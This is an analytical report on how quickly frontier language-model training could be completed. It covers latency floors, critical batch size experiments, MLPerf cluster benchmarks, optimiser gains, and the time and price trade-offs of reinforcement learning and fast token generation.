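Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could be completed in three months. Their formulas can also be used to find the minimum time for a run of a given size, which is the number of training steps multiplied by the shortest possible time per step.

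A model with N weights trains on 20N tokens, so with batches of b tokens it takes 20N/b steps. Each of its L layers needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, one after another. If each takes at least t seconds, then

shortest run = (20N/b) × (4 × L × t) = 80 × N × L × t / b

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model with N weights needs about 120N² operations. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 25 times the size of Llama's, this gives 2.9 trillion weights and 58 trillion tokens. In batches of 4 million tokens, the run takes 14.4 million steps. With 100 layers and 9-microsecond delays, each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the whole run takes at least 14.4 hours.

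If 4 million tokens is the critical batch size, the 14.4 million steps are twice the minimum on McCandlish and colleagues' curve. Larger batches could then reduce the floor towards seven hours, but the cost would rise without limit as the floor approached that figure.

The delays may also be longer than 9 microseconds. In a separate 2024 study of whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI counted eight multiplications per layer where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph counted four. It also allowed for messages between servers passing through several levels of a network. For extremely large clusters, it estimated a delay of roughly 290 to 440 microseconds per layer, compared with 36 in the calculation above. The table gives the floor under both assumptions.

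It also gives a more practical figure, the shortest time a run can take while keeping utilisation high. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time allowed, so a run a quarter of the size can finish in half the time. All these durations follow from the formulas in their paper, though none appears there.

| Size of run | Weights | Shortest efficient run | H100s needed for it | Floor at 36 µs per layer | Floor at 400 µs per layer |
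|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9 trillion | 6 days | 180,000 | 5 hours | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 20 days | 570,000 | 14 hours | 7 days |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 13 trillion | 90 days | 2.6 million | 3 days | 30 days |

Bigger runs have a longer minimum training time because they need more steps. Under the Chinchilla rule, a thousand times the compute means about 32 times as many weights and 32 times as many tokens. If the batch can grow with the cube root of the number of weights, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, the number of steps rises tenfold. Two years before that rule appeared, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend nearly all extra compute on larger models rather than more data. They predicted that steps would grow only with the 0.03 power of compute, or by 23% for a thousandfold increase.

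### Months in practice, hours in theory

Llama 3.1 405B took far longer to train than its theoretical minimum. Epoch AI reports that it trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Its 405 billion weights and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP imply about 16 trillion training tokens, twice what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model that size. With batches of 4 million tokens, training would take 4.1 million steps. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, that would be just over four hours. Even with a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, it would be only two days.

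The run took 72 days because it had 16,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format Llama used, and at that speed 16,000 of them would do the arithmetic in 29 days. The actual time implies a utilisation of about 40%. To finish in four hours, Meta would have needed at least 2.7 million H100s, all working at full speed. Long delays between short bursts of arithmetic would have kept the chips from reaching that speed. But these models suggest that with 80,000 chips, five times as many as it used, Meta could have finished in about two weeks for nearly the same number of chip-hours.

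The floor is therefore far below the months that real runs take, and would be even if the formulas were badly wrong. Because the largest possible run grows with the square of its duration, a hundredfold error in its size corresponds to only a tenfold error in the shortest duration. The floor for 10²⁷ FLOP would then be six days instead of the 14 hours in the table. The figures for efficient runs are less secure, because a tenfold error in duration would turn 20 days into more than six months, and the developer would have to choose between a slow run and an expensive one.

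All of these estimates assume 2024 hardware. That year, Epoch AI put the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expected runs to grow four to five times a year, reaching the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP limit in around three years. At that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 would use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, the middle row of the table. With newer chips and networks, the efficient minimum for such a run could be more or less than 20 days, depending on whether memory and network links have improved as fast as arithmetic speed.

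Developers would also run out of money before latency became the obstacle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, and that is still well below the size at which no number of chips could finish in three months. Developers have other reasons to prefer runs of several months, including the cost of owning chips that sit idle afterwards.

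### Ways to lower the floor

The formula for the shortest run contains a batch size, a number of layers and a delay, and each can change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider larger batches the most promising route. They expect the critical batch size to grow as models improve, because the closer a model's predictions are to the truth, the more examples it takes to detect the remaining error. It is uncertain how fast it will grow. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, their cautious rule gives a critical batch size of about 16 million tokens. A rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek derived from its own experiments gives about 60 million, which would make the shortest possible run almost four times shorter.

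The same uncertainty also affects the estimated size of the largest efficient run. In the simulations, DeepSeek's rule raises it from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Epoch AI's summary adds a third rule, from a paper by Zhang and colleagues published a few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, which puts the limit at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limits from these three plausible rules differ by a factor of up to more than 100,000. Experiments on the critical batch size would narrow this range more than any refinement of the hardware model.

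Another route is to make models shallower and wider. Chips can easily share the work within a layer, but they have to run the layers in order. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model of six wide layers whose loss came within 3% of that of a 48-layer model of about the same size. Having one-eighth as many layers would lower the floor by a factor of eight. But the 3% difference in loss is significant, because by their scaling law, closing it would take nearly 50% more weights. Their models also had only about 1.5 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than those in the table. Epoch AI also mentions experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little damage, though it is unclear whether a model could do without those layers during training.

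A developer can also train a larger model on less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reached a given loss in fewer steps. Epoch AI dismisses this as a way past the latency limit because, under the Chinchilla rule, it yields less capability per unit of compute. A company that cares more about finishing early than about cost may accept that inefficiency, though the larger model would also cost more to run for customers afterwards.

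Hardware with half the latency would halve the floor. But Epoch AI noted that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction may be the most that technology like today's can achieve, because latency would then be only a few times longer than the time a chip needs to fetch a number from its own memory.

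For efficient runs, faster links matter more than shorter delays, and the two work best together. In the simulations, cutting all delays tenfold raised the limit for efficient three-month runs from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every H100 at the speed normally available only inside a server raised it to 4 × 10²⁹, and doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹. If the square rule still holds at such extremes, the shortest efficient run of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall from 20 days to about nine with shorter delays alone, to four or five with faster links alone, and to about ten hours with both. A company cannot just buy the improvement from doing both, because nobody had built such a network, and the paper calls the combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

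## Experiments that trained the same model faster

The formulas for a single run give only a very uncertain estimate of how the critical batch size grows. Researchers have measured it by training the same model many times with batches of different sizes. Cloud companies and chip makers have timed the same training task on clusters of different sizes, and those times also include the delays in moving data between chips.

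### Counting the steps to the same loss

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web text. They first trained each model with a small batch of 256 sequences, each 512 tokens long, and recorded the loss after about 20 tokens per weight. They then trained the model again with larger batches and counted the steps needed to reach the same loss.

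Zhang and colleagues defined the critical batch size as the largest batch at which training takes at most 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. Training at that size therefore uses at most 20% more data and compute. McCandlish and colleagues used a looser standard, under which training at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data. On McCandlish's curve, a 20% overhead occurs at one-fifth of that size. A developer at Zhang's threshold could therefore enlarge its batches fivefold and cut the number of steps by two-thirds, using two-thirds more compute.

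Training programs usually shrink their weight changes on a schedule that requires setting the run's length in advance. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out how long the run should be, so they kept the size of the changes constant and averaged the weights over recent steps, which worked about as well. They also searched for good settings at each batch size, since a badly tuned large batch would look less useful than it is.

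The critical batch size grew when the model and the data grew together. Varying one at a time showed that the data was mostly responsible. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, a model ten times larger could use batches only about 22% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million weights, the critical batch size grew with the 0.47 power of the data, so ten times as much data allowed batches about three times larger. The small effect of model size conflicts with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier finding that the critical batch size depends almost entirely on the loss, because a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data.

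If the batch size grows with the 0.47 power of the data, the number of serial steps grows with the 0.53 power, so ten times the data needs about 3.4 times as many steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had conjectured that the critical batch size grows only with the 1/6 power of compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the data goes with a hundred times the compute, so their conjecture implies batches 2.2 times as large and 4.6 times as many steps.

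Zhang's rule gives a critical batch size of about 67 million tokens for a 10²⁷ FLOP run on 58 trillion tokens. The run would then need about a million steps, including the 20% overhead, compared with 14.4 million at a batch size of 4 million tokens. The theoretical minimum training time would fall from 14 hours to about one hour with the shorter of the two delay estimates, and from seven days to about half a day with the longer. But Zhang and colleagues' longest runs used about 25 billion tokens, so this extrapolates their rule to more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

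### Repeating the measurement

In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues tested the rule with different data, model design and training schedule. They trained hundreds of models at the chip company Cerebras, using 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight. The critical batch size grew as the 0.462 power of the amount of training data, very close to Zhang's figure, although fits that included their larger runs gave exponents of about 0.5. The agreement is good evidence for the growth rate in small models.

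One of their models, with 610 million weights, did increasingly worse as batches grew beyond 252 sequences. Every run used the same amount of data, about 12 billion tokens. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of 252 sequences. Doubling the batch size halved the number of steps and raised the loss only to 2.570, but at 8,064 sequences the loss was 2.891.

The same model also did slightly worse with batches smaller than 252, although McCandlish and colleagues' formula implies that the smallest batch always uses data best. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss, from the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula that accounts for both. The correction matters little to a developer in a hurry, because it affects small batches, which make training slow.

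Bergsma and colleagues also found that a developer in a hurry may do better with a smaller model, because it can be trained on more data with the same compute, and more data permits larger batches. In runs with large batches, models of 266 million weights trained on 80 tokens per weight beat models of 610 million weights trained on 20, in both time and compute. The time comparison assumes that a step takes twice as long in a model twice as large. If the work within each layer could be split across enough chips to make the steps equally fast, the larger models would take less time.

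Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable pattern in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They trained copies of saved checkpoints from two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, for another 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest at which the loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss for smaller batches. Over the course of training, it rose quickly from near zero and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens in both models. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

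If the plateau were permanent, training on more data would take longer, because a run that had reached it would need ten times as many steps for ten times as much data.

| Assumption about the critical batch size | Batch with 10 times the data | Steps with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the 1/6 power of compute | 2.2 times larger | 4.6 times as many |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0 times larger | 3.4 times as many |
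| Bergsma and colleagues, range of fits | 2.9 to 3.4 times larger | 3.0 to 3.5 times as many |
| Stays at Merrill and colleagues' plateau | unchanged | 10 times as many |

The plateau may partly reflect the short test. At 17 million tokens per batch, the test's 2 billion tokens amount to only about 120 steps, and the loss jumps whenever the batch size changes. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test might give a higher figure. The plateau is close to the roughly 19 million tokens that Zhang's rule predicts for OLMo 1B's original training run of 4 trillion tokens, although the two definitions differ.

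Merrill and colleagues then used their measurements to train a new OLMo 1B in fewer steps. They trained it on about 660 billion tokens, starting with batches of 4 million tokens and doubling the batch size twice as the critical size grew. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping the small batch throughout, and the final loss was slightly lower, at 2.543 instead of 2.549. Another run, which used 17 million tokens per batch from the start, took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a loss of 2.551. Differences this small could be chance, but on a separate measure based on question-answering tasks, the small-batch model did best and the large-batch model did worst. The fastest run may therefore have produced a somewhat worse model, even though the training loss was almost the same.

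*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the data rule, using Zhang's formula to set batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, with a 20% safety margin. The formula may underestimate how large a batch can be. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), increasing the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens for a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens raised its loss by at most 0.004, although the formula would put the limit at about 1.2 million.

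### A better optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales each weight's change using that weight's own recent gradients. Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. It adjusts the change to each matrix of weights as a whole. A raw gradient tends to change a matrix strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest, and Muon makes these changes roughly equal in size.

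Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared Muon and AdamW by actual training time. The company trained models of 500 million weights with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. With Muon, it could reach a given loss sooner on the same number of chips, or in the same time on fewer chips. In models of 1 billion weights, AdamW always needed more data than Muon to reach the same loss, and the ratio between the two amounts held steady or grew as the batches got larger. Muon does extra calculations at every update, but the number of calculations doesn't depend on the batch size, so they are a smaller share of the work in the large batches that a developer would use to save time.

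The evidence at very large batch sizes is mixed. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser in several model designs, also found that Muon's advantage over AdamW in data efficiency grew with batch size, and that the optimiser needed about half as much compute as AdamW. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that the advantage shrank at the largest batch sizes in a model with 320 million weights. That experiment was a rough check on a theory, and its model was smaller than any in which Essential AI measured the data ratio.

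The largest test favours Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, using batches two and three times as large as in the original AdamW run. Another model, with 72 billion weights, was trained on 1 trillion tokens and reached a lower loss than its AdamW run with twice the batch size, at least 25 million tokens. This batch is well above the OLMo plateau, which suggests that the plateau is not a general limit. The large-batch runs also started with smaller batches and enlarged them gradually, as Merrill and colleagues did, while the AdamW baseline did not, so some of the gain may come from the gradual increase.

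Better optimisers appear to raise the largest useful batch size, by a factor of two or three in these runs. Tripling the batch size without increasing the loss cuts the number of steps by two-thirds. By Zhang's rule, this would offset the extra steps from an eightfold increase in training data, or about three years of growth at the pace that Epoch AI reported in 2024. But this is a one-off gain, and the number of steps would rise again with more data unless the optimiser also made the critical batch size grow faster with data. Comparing two or three batch sizes at a single amount of training data cannot show whether Muon does this.

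### The same task on more chips

Experiments on batch size mostly measure training in steps, which leaves out the time that chips lose waiting for each other. Benchmark results include that time. In MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, companies train a specified model until it reaches a quality target and report how long it took.

Llama 3.1 405B appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 rounds. In 2025, the cloud company Nebius ran the task on clusters of two sizes. That November, NVIDIA reported a time of ten minutes on more than 5,000 of its Blackwell chips, and the aggregator Particle News gives a time for a smaller cluster in the same round. In June 2026, CoreWeave, another cloud company, used 4,096 chips. NVIDIA lists the fastest time in that round as 7.07 minutes, by Microsoft's Azure on 8,192 chips. Multiplying chips by minutes gives the chip time each company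 used.

| Round | Cluster | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nebius | 512 | 244.6 | 125,200 |
| 2025 | Nebius | 1,024 | 124.5 | 127,500 |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA | 2,560 | 18.79 | 48,100 |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA | over 5,000 | 10 | over 50,000 |
| June 2026 | CoreWeave | 4,096 | 9.77 | 40,000 |
| June 2026 | Azure | 8,192 | 7.07 | 57,900 |

Nebius nearly halved its time while using 2% more chip-minutes. NVIDIA's two entries are also close to perfect scaling, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* puts scaling in an earlier 2025 round at 90% of the ideal. The two entries from 2026 are harder to compare because CoreWeave used a newer chip. CoreWeave estimates that its cluster roughly matched one with 25% more of the older chips. On that basis, Azure took 28% less time than CoreWeave and used about 16% more chip-minutes.

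A newer task, training the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3, gives a cleaner curve because CoreWeave ran it on three sizes of cluster with the same type of chip in the June 2026 round. The last two columns apply that curve to a hypothetical 100-day, $100 million run.

| Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes | Hypothetical run | Price of each further day saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 | 100 days, $100 million | – |
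| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 | 56 days, $112 million | $0.3 million |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 | 36 days, $146 million | $1.8 million |

CoreWeave calls this scaling "near-linear" in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by the entrants. That is fair for the increase to 4,096 chips, which made training 1.79 times faster. But the increase to 8,192 made it only 1.53 times faster, and each day this saves in the hypothetical run costs about seven times as much as a day saved by the first increase. In the same document, Cisco reports that doubling its chips on smaller models achieved 76% to 80% of the ideal speedup, about the same as CoreWeave's increase to 8,192.

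Amdahl's law fits CoreWeave's times fairly well. If 0.64 minutes of the task could not be shortened and the time for the rest halved with each doubling of chips, the law would match the results on 2,048 and 4,096 chips. It would then predict 1.87 minutes on 8,192 chips. CoreWeave needed 2.02, so some overhead probably grew with the cluster.

### From two minutes to a full run

The benchmark covers only a tiny part of real training. DeepSeek-V3's original run processed 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.79 million chip-hours, according to Essential AI's paper. That is about 10,000 times the chip time of CoreWeave's two-minute entry, although DeepSeek's chips were slower. At the best speed NVIDIA reports for the newer chips, 6,338 tokens per second each, 8,192 of them would still need at least 3.3 days to process that many tokens. The benchmark therefore doesn't support NVIDIA's suggestion that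 such clusters can compress multi-month training into minutes or hours.

*Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) reports about 1.27 seconds per step for Azure's Llama run, so the seven-minute entry had only about 330 steps. At that pace, a million steps would take about 15 days. Even with the longer delay estimate, each step took at least 30 times as long as the theoretical minimum for a model with 100 layers, so latency was not yet the main constraint.

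Azure also found that each step took practically the same time on 7,168 chips as on 8,192. Each chip had the same amount of work in both cases, so the larger cluster processed a larger batch. This is evidence that the network could handle the extra chips, but not that the larger cluster would finish training sooner.

Short tasks may make extra chips look less useful than they would be in a long run, because the critical batch size is small when there is little training data. Entries by HPE, a server maker, illustrate this. A single rack of 72 chips took 475 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the program gradually increases the size of its weight changes, and to 50 minutes by also using a smaller batch. HPE entered these results in a division with looser rules, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.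 But the 50-minute run used only 3,600 chip-minutes, less than a tenth of what CoreWeave used to finish about five times sooner. Large batches would waste much less data in a run on trillions of tokens.

Long runs lose time to hardware problems that the benchmark barely captures. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure about every five hours. A two-minute test would almost always avoid one, while a 3.3-day run would have about 15 and lose time to each restart. Chips that slow down also delay the run because, as azinheidarshenas explains, every step has to wait for the slowest chip. CoreWeave checks its hardware for weak parts before starting a large job, but some parts will weaken during a run of several months.

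Benchmarks are therefore better evidence for the shape of the time-cost curve than for the length of a frontier run. Across these clusters, the first doublings of chips added little to the cost of a run, and later ones added more. The cluster size at which speeding up a frontier run would become expensive depends on that run's batch size, network and failure rate, and it changes quickly with software. NVIDIA reports that three months of programming work made DeepSeek-V3's training 1.3 times faster on the same chips, which shortens a run by about a fifth.

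## Reinforcement learning and the price of faster token generation

Pretraining uses text that already exists, so a developer can spread it across thousands of chips at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of its own training material, one token at a time. Each token takes a full pass through the model's layers, and the next pass can't begin until the model has chosen that token. A rollout of 200,000 tokens therefore takes 200,000 passes, one after another.

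In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called synchronous training, the weights change only after every rollout in the batch has finished and received a score. The next batch then starts from the new weights. The run lasts roughly

number of updates × tokens in the longest rollout / tokens per second

plus the time for scoring and for the updates themselves.

### Forty-six days of writing

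Suppose a reinforcement learning run needs 2,000 updates, each update waits for a rollout of 200,000 tokens, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. Each rollout takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, so the run takes four million seconds, or about 46 days. With ten times as many chips, the laboratory could generate ten times as many rollouts in parallel, but each would still take 33 minutes, so the run would still take 46 days. If the model wrote 2.5 times faster, the run would take 18.5 days.

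These numbers are invented, and 100 tokens a second is probably fast for a large model. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which would lengthen the run to 88 days. But that is the speed customers get, and a laboratory can set up its own servers differently.

Faster token generation shortens only part of a rollout. A model that is learning to program also has to run its code and wait for tests. If this took ten minutes per rollout, it would add 14 days to the run however fast the model generated tokens. Generating tokens 2.5 times faster would then cut the total from 60 days to 32, a speed-up of only 1.9 times.

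Rollouts also vary in length, and the slowest one holds up the batch. Suppose that 1% of rollouts reach 200,000 tokens and the rest are at most 50,000. A batch of 100 rollouts has a 63% chance of containing a long one, and a batch of 1,000 almost certainly does, so larger batches make the wait longer on average. When a batch does contain a long rollout, most of the chips are idle for the last 25 of the 33 minutes it takes. The developer could cut off rollouts at 50,000 tokens, but the model would then never learn from attempts that need more.

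### Learning from older attempts

Asynchronous training avoids this wait. Some chips generate rollouts continuously, while others update the weights whenever enough rollouts have finished. *Relax* (2026), which presents one such system, reports that an earlier one, AReaL (2025), made training up to 2.77 times faster. AReaL's developers compared it with synchronous systems on the same number of chips and reported final results that were as good or better. The speedup is their best case, and because the number of chips was the same, it mainly reflects how long chips sit idle in synchronous training.

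A laboratory can save more time by also adding chips, if it accepts outdated data. The data is outdated because the model's weights are updated while slow rollouts are still running. Suppose each update can use rollouts that started from weights up to k updates old. A 33-minute rollout can then span k + 1 updates, so the updates can come k + 1 times as often. For the run of 2,000 updates, this gives the following durations.

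| Oldest weights allowed | At 100 tokens a second | At 250 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Current (synchronous) | 46 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 update old | 23 days | 9.3 days |
| 3 updates old | 11.6 days | 4.6 days |
| 7 updates old | 5.8 days | 2.3 days |

At a given writing speed, the last row needs eight times as many chips for generation as the first, but the same number of chip-hours, because the laboratory produces the same rollouts in an eighth of the time. The table leaves out the time for the updates. It also assumes that training on old rollouts improves the model as much as training on fresh ones, which becomes less plausible in the lower rows, where the rollouts are older. In the synchronous run, the model goes through 2,000 rounds of generating rollouts, having them scored and trying again with updated weights. When the rollouts are seven updates old, the same 2,000 updates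 contain only about 250 such rounds in sequence.

An old rollout may also contain mistakes that the model no longer makes. To compensate, training programs compare how likely the old and current weights are to produce each token and limit the influence of tokens on which the two differ widely. AReaL uses a training rule adapted to outdated data. If the last row still needed 50% more updates, the run would take 8.7 days instead of 5.8 and use 50% more chip-hours. That is far less than 46 days, so the floor in the original example applies only to synchronous training. The floor for asynchronous training depends on how old the data can be before the model stops learning well.

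### More compute, smaller gains

The largest public study of these questions is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 chip-hours. It also proposes an asynchronous training recipe called ScaleRL. In its experiments, a model's score followed an S-shaped curve as the compute spent on reinforcement learning increased. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey of the field, gives the curve as

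score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C is the compute spent so far, and Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. B measures how quickly the score rises. If B is 1, the model achieves 80% of the possible gain at four times Cmid and 90% at nine times Cmid, so a developer who settles for 80% instead of 90% needs less than half the compute. If the longer run took 46 days and compute were proportional to time, the shorter one would take about 20. The developer would save that time without spending more money, but the model would be less capable.

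The curve can also save research time by letting a laboratory identify a poor recipe before a run finishes. The study followed a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to an earlier part of the run closely predicted the rest.

Larger batches and longer rollouts both raised the performance ceiling but made early progress less efficient. A developer with enough chips can generate the additional rollouts of a larger batch in parallel, so its early inefficiency costs mostly money. Longer rollouts add calendar time because they add steps that must run in sequence. The ScaleRL study measured progress against compute, not days, so its results don't show how many updates a larger batch would save. Experiments on critical batch size do show this for pretraining.

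Model size made the most difference. A larger model, which uses 17 billion weights for each token, matched the 8-billion-weight model's results with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and then surpassed them. Starting with a larger model may therefore shorten this stage, but the laboratory has to pretrain that model first.

### Why faster writing costs more

To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips can read them all in about 5 milliseconds, so this method limits it to about 200 tokens a second for any single text. But the chips can use each block of weights they read to write the next token of many texts at once. This lowers the cost per token, although each text progresses more slowly.

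Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled this trade-off between the cost per token and the speed of generating a single text. His model includes limits from arithmetic, memory, network capacity and delays, and it searches for the fastest arrangement of chips at each cost. In one of his examples, a company serves Llama 3 70B on a server like this one at 70 tokens a second per text, using 15% of the server's arithmetic capacity. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the server can generate roughly 120 texts at once.

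A much simpler model than Erdil's shows where the trade-off comes from. Let a be the time needed to read the weights and b the extra time for each text. If the server writes n texts together, then

time per token = a + bn

server time used per token = a/n + b

The table uses 5 milliseconds for a and an invented 0.05 milliseconds for b.

| Texts written together | Tokens per second for each text | Cost per token, relative to the first row |
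|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 167 | 4 |
| 1 | 198 | 67 |

Writing 50% faster than in the first row costs a third more per token, and writing 2.5 times faster costs four times as much. Beyond that point, the price climbs steeply for very little speed. Dividing each quantity by its minimum gives

(time per token/a − 1)(server time used per token/b − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues found the same curve for batch size in pretraining. In both cases, sharing makes the work cheaper, and part of the job takes a fixed time no matter how little the chips share.

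Measurements on real servers also show large savings from sharing a server among more requests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment with a medical language model in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the server handled 48 requests at once instead of eight.

A provider can lower the fixed time a by using tensor parallelism across more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. Network delays eventually limit this, as they do in pretraining. A provider can also use different hardware, such as Cerebras's very large chips, which have much faster memory on the chip itself. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model can write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. At 750 tokens a second, the 46-day synchronous run would take six days.

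### What providers charge for speed

Several companies sell the same model at more than one speed, and their price lists show what the extra speed costs. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that it wrote 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price, or $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens, with a half-price offer until 16 February. The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that newer and more capable model at $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode, which is again up to 2.5 times faster.

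OpenAI's early offers provided a smaller speedup. *Speed*, a guide to OpenAI's programming tool Codex, described a mode that was 1.5 times faster and cost twice as much for GPT-5.4 and 2.5 times as much for GPT-5.5.

The next table applies these offers to the 46-day synchronous run, assuming that generating its rollouts at standard speed costs $10 million.

| Offer | Speed | Price | Length of run | Extra cost per day saved |
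|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1× | 1× | 46 days | – |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5× | 2× | 31 days | $0.65 million |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5× | 2.5× | 31 days | $0.97 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | up to 2.5× | 6× | 18.5 days | $1.80 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | 18.5 days | $0.36 million |

The points come from different models and dates, so they don't form a single curve. But within a year, Anthropic's price for each day saved fell by 80%. Cheaper technology may explain part of the fall. Anthropic may also have priced the first version high because it had little capacity to spare, or it may now accept a smaller profit on faster generation.

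Advertised speeds can also differ from what customers get. The software company WorkOS ran the same programming task four times on each of several OpenAI services. The median time was 1,544 seconds on the standard developer service and 1,052 seconds on the priority service, a speed-up of 1.47. WorkOS estimated the cost at $10.73 and $20.36 a run, or about $0.02 for each second saved. Codex's fast mode took 1,569 seconds, no faster than the standard developer service, but cost almost three times as much. Small differences mean little with only four runs per service, but buyers need to know which service a speed multiple is measured against.

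OpenAI later renamed the priority service Fast mode. *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times faster for GPT-5.6 Sol, but commits only to more than 80 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, the example run would take 58 days.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the widest range of prices. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in batch mode, $40 at standard speed, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast mode. The Ultrafast price rises to $240 in March 2027. The list gives no speeds, and the 14-fold figure for Ultrafast is for a different model, so these prices can't go in the table.

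OpenAI also charges 30% less than the standard price if customers can wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% less if they can wait up to eight. These discounts suit parallel work, such as grading thousands of test answers overnight, but are useless for a long serial chain. A run of 2,000 updates would take 167 days if each update waited the full two hours, and almost two years if each waited eight.

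Laboratories don't pay list prices to use their own models, but they get fewer tokens from each chip when they speed up generation. If Anthropic's prices roughly reflect its costs, generating tokens 2.5 times faster about halves the number of tokens each chip produces. Customer prices are weaker evidence about very large purchases, because Anthropic's *Fast mode* page also lists separate limits on each customer's use of fast generation.

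Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks because speed matters less for them. That makes sense for a customer who can do something else while waiting. But a laboratory doing a synchronous training run may have thousands of chips idle until one long rollout finishes, so it could reasonably pay for faster generation on that rollout alone.

Faster token generation can also shorten the research that comes before a large run. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but that Ultrafast lets them complete several rounds in a working day. OpenAI sells Ultrafast and gives no measurements to support this claim. The speedup can only apply to experiments that spend most of their time generating tokens, since faster generation doesn't speed up the training of a test model.

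### Problems with no parallel shortcut

A laboratory could try to avoid long rollouts by having the model write many short answers at once and keeping the best. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that this can't work for some problems. Computer scientists distinguish between a calculation's work, the total number of operations, and its depth, the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million operations of work, but its depth is only 20, because enough chips could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

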